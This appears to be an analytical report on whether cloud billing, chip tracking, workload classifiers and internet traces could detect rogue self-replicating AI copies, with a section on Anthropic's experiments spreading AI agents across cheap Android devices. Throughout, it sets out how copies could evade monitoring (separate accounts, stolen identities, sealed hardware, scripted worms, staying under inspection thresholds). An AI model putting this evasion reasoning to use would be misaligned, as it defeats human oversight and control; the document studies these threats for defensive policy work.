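The copy's bill would show one accelerator running day and night, perhaps with a large download on the first day when the weights arrived. A small firm with a chatbot on its website could have much the same bill. Growth would be easier to notice, at least if the copies shared an account, because the customer would have ten machines after ten days and about a thousand after thirty. Egan and Heim point out that accelerators are so scarce that customers must request large numbers in advance, usually through a sales team. The sales team would then have a reason to ask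 questions, though it would also have an interest in making the sale.

Egan and Heim's scheme relies on a running count of these chip-hours. The company multiplies the hours by the speed of the chip to estimate how many arithmetic operations the customer could have carried out. The company receives a warning when the total passes, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the identity checks loses access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers are either far below the threshold or far above it.

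Rogue copies would be among the tiny fractions. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for a single training run. Suppose that an accelerator carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. The time one accelerator needs to reach the threshold is then

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 7,900 years

A developer reaches the threshold by using tens of thousands of accelerators at once. Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or nearly 15,000 accelerator-years. Their figure is higher than the earlier one because they assume each chip does about half as much useful work. A single copy of a rogue AI would fall far short of the threshold on either figure.

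Lower thresholds exist. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, collected the ones in laws and treaty proposals, and they differ by a factor of 100,000. At the speed assumed above, one accelerator would reach them after these times:

| Threshold in operations | Where it comes from | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | the lowest of the treaty proposals | 29 days |
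| 10^23 | another treaty proposal | 7.9 years |
| 10^24 | a proposal for certifying countries' AI rules | 79 years |
| 10^25 | the European Union's AI Act | 790 years |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 7,900 years |

These thresholds all refer to training, so a copy that only runs inference would be exempt. If a cloud company applied the lowest threshold to all chip-hours regardless of purpose, it would flag the copy after 29 days, by which time there could be about 800 copies. It would also flag every honest customer who had rented a single accelerator for a month.

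If the copies of a rogue AI all shared one account and doubled every three days, their cumulative computing would trigger the warning at 50% of the 10^26-operation threshold on day 55, with about 330,000 copies running, and would reach the threshold itself three days later. The copies would probably run out of machines to rent long before then. If each copy opened its own account, no account would ever trigger a warning.

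Egan and Heim expected AI developers to split up work across several cloud companies, much as some bank customers split up cash. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. Heim and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies could share information. Egan and Heim mention a method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists, but they warn that US competition law might restrict such exchanges.

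These remedies work better against developers than against replicating AIs. A developer who splits one training run across several companies loses speed, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best on fast links within one building. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, so they can run at different companies without slowing down. Comparing customer lists also works only if the same name, card or address appears more than once, and it may not if each copy uses a different stolen identity.

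Training thresholds have another weakness, which also affects their original purpose. They assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing used to train it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is becoming less true, because users can get more out of a finished model by giving it more time to work on each problem or by adding tools and software around it. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with only four billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models once it could generate many attempts and combine them. A rogue copy could therefore become more capable without any further training, and a training threshold would not apply. Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules about training and add others, including some for the cloud companies whose machines run AI systems.

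Policy proposals have been slow to move beyond training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" for stopping large training runs, with identity checks on buyers of compute and a register of chips. This is a reasonable way to address the risk that somebody will build a dangerous model, but it does little about one that already exists and fits on a single accelerator.

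### Patterns of chip and network use

Cloud companies also measure power consumption and traffic between computers to maintain their data centres, and some record how busy each accelerator is and how fast it reads from its memory.

Large-scale training is distinctive because thousands of accelerators run at a nearly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate very little with the internet. A rogue AI copy running on a single accelerator would exchange no data with other accelerators in the data centre and would communicate continually with the internet, as an ordinary inference service does.

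A few signs might reveal the copy. A chatbot for customers in one country is usually busier by day than by night, whereas an agent working for itself might be just as busy at night. An agent that attacked other servers would contact many unfamiliar addresses, and their owners might complain. But many honest customers also process large collections of documents overnight, and security companies routinely scan the internet. Power consumption is even less useful for detecting a copy on one machine. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, or 17 kilowatt-hours a day, whereas Ansari gives a figure of 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022.

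Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs into types, on measurements like these. Heim and colleagues cite the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds technical records of over 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Ansari cites the same figure as the accuracy in identifying AI training, a somewhat different task. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on other kinds of supercomputer jobs using power consumption alone.

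Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly produced the test jobs themselves, using standardised software and only a few kinds of hardware. Real customers use a wider range of both, and the patterns change as engineers find new ways to train models. Even an error rate of 5% could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

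The early tests also included no jobs disguised to fool the classifier. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Two studies have since begun to do so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared chip readings from 93 training jobs with readings from 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs of other kinds. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training jobs as inference or as work unrelated to machine learning.

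Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used physical signals from the chips instead. An inspector can record these without the operator's cooperation, whereas an operator can falsify a chip's own software readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not encountered. Training was distinguishable mainly when the system updated the model's weights. Gargiulo then tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each against a detector trained on the other three disguises. The detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four. Gargiulo does not claim that these four disguises cover everything a determined operator could try.

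Classifiers have now been tested against disguise, and the first results are fairly encouraging for enforcing limits on training. They are much less useful against replication, because the researchers are trying to catch customers who train a model while pretending to run one. A rogue copy really is running a model, so even a perfect classifier would label its work as inference and not flag it. The exception is a rogue AI that trains a successor, but even then the small adjustments Segerie worried about would take far less computing than the training runs these rules are meant to find.

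Heim and colleagues also propose that customers declare what they are doing, so that the cloud company can compare the declaration with its measurements. A rogue AI copy could declare that it runs a language model for paying clients, which might well be true.

### The customer's code and data

An investigator who could read the contents of the rented machine would be able to settle most of these questions, because they would find the model's weights, the agent's instructions and the record of what it had done. But according to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies open a customer's data only with permission, when they must do so to maintain the hardware, or when the law compels them. The contents are therefore mainly useful for confirming a suspicion raised by other evidence.

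A cloud company could scan for weights stolen from a closed developer. No ordinary customer has a legitimate copy, so a match would be very strong evidence of theft, though a thief could defeat the scan by altering the file enough. If the rogue AI is an open-weight model, a match would not reveal it, because honest customers download and run the same file. An investigator would have to work out from the agent's instructions and activity that nobody is in charge of it.

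Some newer chips can check a claim about a job without exposing the rest of it. They contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will use it to prove facts to a cloud company or a regulator, such as that they ran a certain safety test. A cloud company could conceivably ask for proof of which model a customer is running. These methods were still unproven in everyday commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. The hardware also protects anyone who rents it, so a rogue copy could use it to keep the cloud company from seeing what it is doing.

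Cloud companies can easily close an account, and many do so routinely. But Heim and colleagues judged that, without looking directly at customers' code or data, companies could not yet shut off a particular model everywhere it is running, such as an AI that behaves like a computer worm. If somebody reports one rogue copy, the company can shut that copy down almost at once, but it may have no quick way to find the others.

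### Agents that rent a model instead of a machine

Some agents would not need an accelerator. The text-file agents in *Personality Self-Replicators*, for example, use another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. Such an agent can run on the cheapest kind of server or on a laptop.

A cloud company that rented out the server would see a customer paying a few dollars a month for an ordinary machine with light traffic. Monitoring that starts from a list of accelerator customers would miss this customer. The accelerators that run the model belong to the company offering it, or to a cloud company it rents them from, and the agent's requests are mixed with those of many other users. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but add that similar methods could help if governments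 decided to regulate those services.

The company that runs the model can see more than the cloud company. It knows the account and payment details, and it can usually read the requests. If an agent asked for help opening accounts under false names, the company could see the request and cut the agent off. This is more effective with a closed model, which no other company offers, than with an open-weight model, which the agent can get from another supplier. An agent could also use a stolen API key, the password that identifies a paying customer, and its requests would then appear under the victim's account.

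### A hundred rogue copies among a million accounts

A cloud company could still try to combine the weak signals. Suppose it built a detector that looked for new accounts with unusual payment methods, accelerators that never rest and traffic unrelated to anyone's working hours. Suppose also that it had a million accounts, that rogue copies operated 100 of them, and that the detector caught 90% of the rogue accounts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the honest ones. These would be excellent results for such vague signals. The company would receive

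- 0.9 × 100 = 90 true alarms
- 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

If the detector wrongly flagged one honest account in a thousand, as the example assumes, only about one alarm in twelve would be real. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest accounts, there would be about 50,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. The published accuracy figures of 95% and 97% are not false-alarm rates, so they can't be used directly in this calculation, but they suggest that the classifiers make far more than one mistake in a thousand.

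If each false alarm takes an hour to investigate, ten people working eight hours a day can clear all 1,090 in about 14 working days. But the average alarm would then wait nearly seven working days, well over the 4.3-day limit for a population that doubles every three days. The company would need at least 16 investigators to bring the average wait below that limit, and more to allow for the time that passes before the alarm.

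A second check could shorten the queue. The company might ask every flagged customer for identity documents and a video call, which would be a nuisance for an honest customer but considerably harder for an AI. If this check caught 90% of the flagged rogue accounts and wrongly failed 1% of the honest ones, the queue would shrink to 81 rogue accounts and about ten honest ones. This calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons, but an AI with a human accomplice might get through both.

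The ten rogue accounts that the detector missed matter because they could keep replicating. If the company removed 90% of copies the moment they started but never found the other 10%, and each new copy had the same one-in-ten chance of escaping, the population would still double, but every 30 days instead of every three. That would give people time to find the survivors by other means. But if the survivors escaped using a trick they could pass on to their successors, growth would barely slow.

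### When the cloud company is also the AI developer

These methods assume that the cloud company and its customer are different organisations. Google runs its AI models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues note that, at the time of writing, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, as Anthropic did with Amazon. In such cases both sides gain from rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong reason to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same rules to apply to computing that a company describes as internal.

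A rogue copy on its developer's own cluster would not need a credit card or a false name. It could start jobs with the permissions of the employee it was working for, and the cost would go into a research budget where one more accelerator might not stand out. Unlike an ordinary cloud company, the developer can read everything on its own machines, including the agent's instructions and the record of its actions. Even so, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded in its 2026 assessment that agents inside the four companies it studied could already start small unauthorised deployments, but would struggle to hide them from an investigation.

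Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny of companies that are both AI developers and cloud providers, and protection for whistleblowers. For detecting replication, the most useful outside check might simply be for an auditor to pick running jobs at random and ask the company to name the person who wanted each one.

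## Which computers can be tracked and which cannot

Cloud companies have records only of the machines they rent out. A rogue copy could also run on an accelerator owned by a university, a gaming PC, or a television box. Researchers have proposed ways to track accelerators, some of which would work today. Home computers and gadgets are far harder to track, and experiments from October 2026 give some idea of how useful they would be to a rogue AI.

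### Large clusters are hard to hide

Data-centre accelerators are unusually easy to track for electronic equipment. Only a few firms can make them, and most are in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s draw up to seven megawatts before cooling, and an electricity company would notice that. Ansari adds that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But neither method shows what the computers are doing. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often they would raise a false alarm.

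Governments could use such readings to check a register in which owners would have to list every cluster above a certain size. Executive Order 14110, a US order that has since been revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second whose network links also exceeded 100 gigabits a second. An H100 can theoretically carry out about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. A register with that threshold would list the sites where companies train the largest models, but a rogue copy on one accelerator could run at any smaller site, or at a listed one, without changing the register.

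### Following individual chips

A register of chips would be more detailed, listing each accelerator's serial number, owner and address, with the entry updated after every sale. Ansari points out that US limits on chip exports to China rely on someone being able to tell where a chip ends up and who uses it, but the export rules provide no way to find out. A register would help, but a dishonest owner could sell a chip abroad without updating the entry.

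Timing a signal could expose such a sale. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine, so the check depends on keeping the key secret.

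The same key could sign reports about the chip's work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that log traces of what they have run, which a verifier could analyse without exposing the owner's models or data. Some of the necessary security features are already common, because they also protect against hackers. But a government would have to trust whoever supplied the chips, and owners might have to replace insecure older ones.

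Another proposal would have the chip enforce a limit on its own use. Ansari describes a design by a researcher named Petrie, in which thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip keep track of a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. The blocks control circuits that the chip needs to work, so a chip with no valid licence would stop. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

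Researchers designed all these methods to catch owners who misreport where their chips are or how they use them. When a rogue AI hijacks an accelerator, the owner is honest and the chip is where it should be, so it would pass the location check. A signed report might list a Qwen model, which the owner could well be running anyway. A usage allowance would help a little more, since the copy would use up the owner's allotted computations and the owner would want to know why they had run out early.

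### What works today

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms of this kind on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Billing records and rough power monitoring are rated "currently deployable". Identity checks on customers are one step lower, and metering on the chip is one step lower again because it has no working prototypes. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them through the firmware, the chip's built-in software.

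Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few firms for much longer than that, which would make new requirements harder to impose.

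Ansari thinks meters of this sort can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find, which is the standard for nuclear inspections. That seems reasonable for a treaty between governments, but it offers less protection against a rogue AI that breaks into a server over the internet, since the AI never has to touch the hardware.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification for international agreements. In principle, each layer could verify compliance even if the other five failed.

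| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, and a verifier analyses the logs | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that governments may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
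| Physical sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and inspectors check that declared jobs are reproducible | Somebody has to make and install the sensors and probably build separate, trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
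| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but they are the least useful against a rogue AI. A government needs engineers to train a model secretly, and any of them might talk. A rogue AI without accomplices has no staff, so a whistleblower could report it only after noticing something odd.

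Rogue copies could also stay below the scale that inspectors would check. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors leave smaller users alone. Even thousands of copies, if spread over hundreds of owners, would not bring any single site near that threshold.

Treaty verification could still help with insider infiltration, in which a rogue AI uses its own developer's accelerators. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for all the computing in known AI data centres, and a rogue AI's work would not appear among the declared jobs. Measurement error limits how small a discrepancy the inspectors could find. If a site has 10,000 accelerators and the sensors are accurate to within 1%, a rogue AI could use up to 100 of them before the totals looked wrong.

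### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

A register of accelerators would not list home computers, many of which are poorly protected. Zhou and Freeman's October study at Anthropic tested how far an AI worm could get on such devices. According to the Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on volny.centrum.cz, they divided the worm's task into five steps: find a device, gain the right to run code on it, send over the weights and supporting software, start inference there, and repeat the process from the new device.

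They first checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that they bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion weights. The model was too large for any one box, which had at most four gigabytes of memory. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains that each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The boxes were on one local network. If they were in 15 different homes, they would take longer to exchange data, and the model would run more slowly.

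In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model with nine billion weights, had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of machine, including small Nvidia computers, Macs, ordinary servers, a Google AI chip and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card. When the model could pass notes on to the next generation, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to volny.centrum.cz.

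Zhou and Freeman tested replication on eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. They gave an agent the first device and let it spread through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which programmers use to control a device from another computer. They had left ADB open with no password. The agent ran on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The other models could ask a larger model for help but seldom did. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the sequence.

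### How much the device study shows

No model in the device test copied itself, which is the most important limitation. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the simulated devices. Tom's Hardware rightly concludes that Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating on consumer hardware by itself. Zhou and Freeman agree, saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Palisade's Qwen models did copy themselves, but onto servers with accelerators.

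Zhou and Freeman describe a floor, the smallest model that can carry out the whole sequence, and a ceiling, the largest model that the devices can hold. Their study focused on models of up to 30 billion weights, and GLM-5.2 is about 25 times that size, so the floor is still well above the ceiling. They forecast that a 30-billion-weight model might reach the required ability at the end of 2026, based on the past trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The Straits Times reports that they expect small replicators that carry their own weights soon after.

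This forecast is less certain than its date suggests. A general index may not track the particular skills that replication needs, such as recovering after a failed installation. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 itself passed only a test that made access easy. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Zhou and Freeman as calling the test an upper bound on real-world success for that reason. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, finds the results unsurprising and in line with similar work, but notes that nobody has independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than rogue AI.

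The open connection is realistic, at least for this kind of device. Standard Android keeps ADB off by default and asks the user to approve a new connection, but volny.centrum.cz reports that some cheap boxes leave the factory with it open. Kimwolf, a botnet that researchers documented early in 2026, exploited such boxes and infected more than two million devices at its peak. So an AI worm would have real targets, though a test on these boxes is weak evidence about certified devices with the usual protections.

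Kimwolf is also evidence for a different objection, that ordinary malicious software can already do this. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. A language model might add adaptability, as in the CleverHans Lab's experimental worm. Mirai, a botnet from 2016, could infect only devices that its prepared attacks and list of default passwords worked on. The result for Qwen3.5-9B on eight kinds of hardware is some evidence of this adaptability in getting software to run, but Zhou and Freeman did not test whether the model could break into those machines.

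### The case for keeping rogue AIs on weak hardware

Tracking accelerators might slow a rogue AI even if the tracking missed every copy running on a television box. An AI that couldn't safely use data centres would have to run on worse machines, where it would think and copy itself more slowly and get less done.

The figures from the device study show how large this handicap could be. If a worm took over as many boxes as Kimwolf did and used 15 for each copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma at once, with a combined output equal to that of roughly 40 H100s. One H100 would therefore match the output of about 50,000 boxes, which would cost $2.75 million to buy. Tom's Hardware warns that the comparison is messy, and the estimate may well be wrong by a large factor. But even if it is ten times too high, a rogue AI would gain as much computing power from renting one accelerator unnoticed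 as from hijacking 5,000 television boxes.

A single copy would also be slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, it would write about 34,000 tokens a day, or some 25,000 English words. Most people write less than that in a day, but an agent uses most of its words on reasoning and commands. If it writes 500 tokens before each action, it acts about once every 21 minutes. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour to break into a server and set up a working copy there.

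Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up inference on a new device would take Gemma between 71 and 150 hours at the speed of the boxes, and the smaller Qwen model between 28 and 51 hours. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes them as expecting "a doubling time of days". Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent 6,300 years, even at 28 hours each. However, every new copy could share the work. Growing from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that would take between 50 and 106 days, as long as the worm never runs short of targets and nobody removes any copies.

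The speed of replication depends largely on whether a copy has to repeat the set-up for each box. A new copy of Gemma needs 15 boxes. If every box took the full set-up time, each doubling would take between 44 and 94 days, and reaching Kimwolf's size would take between two and four and a half years. But boxes of the same model are nearly identical, so an AI could work out the procedure once, save it as a script and run it on the other 14. The gains from passing on notes suggest that even small AI models can benefit from earlier attempts.

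### When weak hardware stops being a handicap

Such a script would weaken the argument considerably. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid worm that uses ordinary code for routine steps and consults the model only when something unexpected happens. It could spread nearly as fast as a conventional worm wherever its script worked, and the model's speed of 0.39 tokens a second would slow it only when it met an unfamiliar device. It also would not need a model on every machine. Human programmers could build such a worm more easily than a rogue AI could, but an AI that can write a set-up script has already done much of the work of building one.

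Better small models would also help a rogue AI, since it could do more with the same 34,000 tokens. For now, a model small enough to run on a single cheap device is not very reliable. Saxton put a one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed his rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list. One home test is very little evidence about the next generation of models, but it illustrates how far a model of this size may be from running a long break-in without mistakes.

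Having many devices helps with tasks that can be divided among them. The 133,000 copies would together write about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough to send personalised scam messages to a great many people. Slow copies can share this work because the messages don't depend on one another. Adding devices doesn't speed up a long piece of reasoning, because each step needs the result of the one before. A large population on weak hardware might therefore be capable of fraud but poor at planning.

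Many computers outside surveillance are also more powerful than the argument assumes. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each weight to four bits would shrink Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, to about 14 gigabytes, small enough for that card. Compression might lower the model's success rate, but on that card it would run far faster than a model spread over television boxes. Gaming PCs belong to individuals, usually have no professional administrator, and would not appear in a register of data-centre accelerators. The television boxes are probably among the worst untracked hardware that a rogue AI could use.

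TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's warning that more advanced replicators could get past data centres' defences and use the hardware to spread further. By the earlier estimate, one hijacked server with eight H100s would be equivalent to 400,000 television boxes, so a rogue AI could get most of its computing power from break-ins even if they rarely succeeded. Checking who owns or rents a chip would show only the legitimate owner, so the protection would come from the owner's security team.

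Surveillance handicaps a rogue AI only to the extent that it keeps the AI off good hardware. Tight control of rented accelerators would close one route but leave gaming PCs and poorly secured servers open. Such control would handicap an AI that can take over only unsecured television boxes, but that kind of AI is also the least dangerous.

### Traces that outsiders can find

AI copies not covered by any register may still leave traces on the internet. *Signals in the Noise*, based partly on interviews with 14 practitioners, lists 12 traces that might reveal a loss of control and rates how feasible it is to observe each one.

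Some public records could reveal new machines. When a program looks up a website's name, it leaves a record in the internet's address system, and some organisations collect these records. Public logs also list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An investigator who found dozens of new servers with the same unusual settings might suspect replication. *Signals in the Noise* also suggests looking for habits that copies share, such as a preference for certain domain names or cloud companies. These methods suit copies that run public servers, but a hijacked television box that only answers other hijacked boxes needs no website or certificate.

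The study calls traffic to the companies that run AI models for others the most reliable structural detection point currently available, because an agent that relies on a leading model has to send each request to one of a small number of providers. This works for the text-file agents that rent a model, but not for a worm that carries its own weights, which does not need to contact a provider. The study also claims that outsiders could watch this traffic without special access, which is hard to accept for traffic that leaves a stranger's computer. Its interviewees compared the method to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and it gets only a medium rating for feasibility.

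Behaviour can also reveal an AI. The interviewees put most trust in what an agent produces, especially if it does far more than a task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Published conversations in which an AI misbehaves are easy to collect and score high for feasibility and value, but they exist only if the AI talks to people who find its behaviour strange enough to share. Activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of programming without a break, gets a low rating for value because it is easy to imitate. A copy running on television boxes and acting three times an hour would not work at that pace anyway.

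Replication is among the harder things to observe. *Signals in the Noise* rates the feasibility of detecting it as low from public information but high if regulators gain access to companies' private data. It also finds that the traces shrink as AI moves from cloud services to machines that users run themselves. According to the paper, public sources alone probably won't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed case.

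For home devices, internet providers hold the useful private data. TechRadar reports that an AI worm would send several gigabytes to each newly infected device, and that the machines sharing a model would exchange unusual traffic. Television boxes routinely download gigabytes of video, so the download might not stand out. A box that uploads gigabytes to strangers' homes, or exchanges data with the same 14 other boxes all day, would be much easier to notice. The worm could send its files more slowly to avoid detection, but it would then take longer to double in number.

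Internet providers can also quarantine customers whose devices they find to be infected. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in an earlier clean-up of Mirai, providers cut these customers off from most of the internet until they had dealt with the problem. This removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. If the chance of an infection being removed stayed constant over time, infections lasted 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without.

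An AI worm that doubled every 71 hours would keep spreading unless its copies lasted less than 4.3 days on average, so even quarantine at Mirai's pace would be too slow. If it doubled every 150 hours, the limit would be nine days, and quarantine would shrink the worm but doing nothing would not. These figures leave out the time a provider needs to recognise an infection. Losing one machine might stop a copy that needs all 15, unless the worm kept spares ready.

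## Why learning from the real world takes time

Weak hardware slows a rogue AI only until it finds something better to run on, but a faster chip doesn't shorten delays that come from outside the computer. An AI that writes a program can test it and learn within seconds whether it works. If it pays for a server with a stolen card, the bank may approve the payment just as quickly, but the cardholder typically has about four months to dispute it. The AI may therefore not learn for weeks that this way of paying has failed.

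Other results come only after a person makes a decision, such as whether a supplier accepts a new company as a customer, or after a physical process finishes. Bacteria usually take a night to grow into visible colonies, and engineers normally wait 28 days before testing concrete for its full design strength.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast fast and slow feedback in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but over more than two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the software. Mistakes on a real road are dangerous, so developers couldn't expand the tests much from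 one round to the next.

### The argument that a rogue AI would rise slowly

Applied to a rogue AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. To gain lasting power, an AI must succeed at tasks that it cannot simulate well, such as winning people's trust or running a business.
2. It has to learn these tasks from many real attempts.
3. The attempts produce results at human speed.
4. Each attempt may leave a trace, such as a complaint or a disputed payment.
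5. The AI's rise is therefore slow and visible.

None of the authors discussed here defends exactly this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the support for its claims about learning, but they reject the view of AI as an autonomous agent that shapes its own future. They point out that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn on the job in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Privacy limits how much one organisation's experience can help in another. They also expect hard limits on how fast experiments with people can run, from drug tests to economic policy, because societies won't accept the harm that much faster ones would cause.

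Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI adoption to take decades. One study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get clear productivity gains from electricity, largely because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Slow adoption could indirectly restrain a rogue AI by leaving it fewer systems to misuse, such as company payment systems open to AI agents.

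Their examples concern lawful products, however, which weakens the analogy. Carmakers test cautiously because they answer to regulators, courts and customers. A rogue AI might not care whom its experiments hurt, and would need to be careful only if a failed attempt could lead somebody to it. If people didn't notice its attempts, society's limits on experiments would mostly not constrain it, although it would still have to wait for results.

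In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also names slow outside processes as a limit on what AI can do, but he still expects very fast progress. In passages quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, he proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much additional intelligence helps when other things are also scarce. He then forecasts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He has in mind an AI that does all of a biologist's tasks, not just data analysis.

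The two positions are compatible. Learning sped up tenfold would still be very slow compared with AlphaZero's few hours, but it would turn a year's work into about five weeks. For containment, the useful comparison is with the time people take to notice and respond. Five weeks is plenty for a security team that is already investigating, but not for one that takes two months to hear of the problem.

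### Twenty weeks, however many copies

Suppose that a rogue AI wants a sham company to become a trusted customer of a chip distributor. It needs twenty rounds of contact, each takes a week, and it can't choose its next step until it knows how the last one went. The time required is

20 rounds × 1 week = 20 weeks

with one copy or with a million. The limit applies to learning and not to copying.

Extra copies can help within a round. Suppose the AI has to make twenty choices, each with ten options, only one of which works. A single copy that tries one option a week needs 110 weeks on average. Ten copies can try all the options for a choice at once and finish in twenty weeks.

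A thousand copies may do better by guessing ahead. Three choices with ten options each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, so the copies could try them all in one week. At three choices a week, they would settle all twenty in seven weeks. This works for the wording, price and timing of an offer, because the AI can choose all three before it hears back. It doesn't work when one event has to happen before the next can begin. For example, a company founded seven weeks ago can't have two years of genuine accounts. The AI could forge them, but the distributor might discover the forgery.

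Trying many things at once also requires enough people to try them on. A scam email has billions of possible targets, but far fewer distributors sell AI accelerators in bulk. If a thousand unfamiliar companies approached them in one week, it would probably attract attention.

### What an AI can learn without making attempts

The twenty-week figure applies only to an AI that starts without the skill. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people have negotiated, sold things and deceived one another. If that text shows what works, the AI can skip the attempts.

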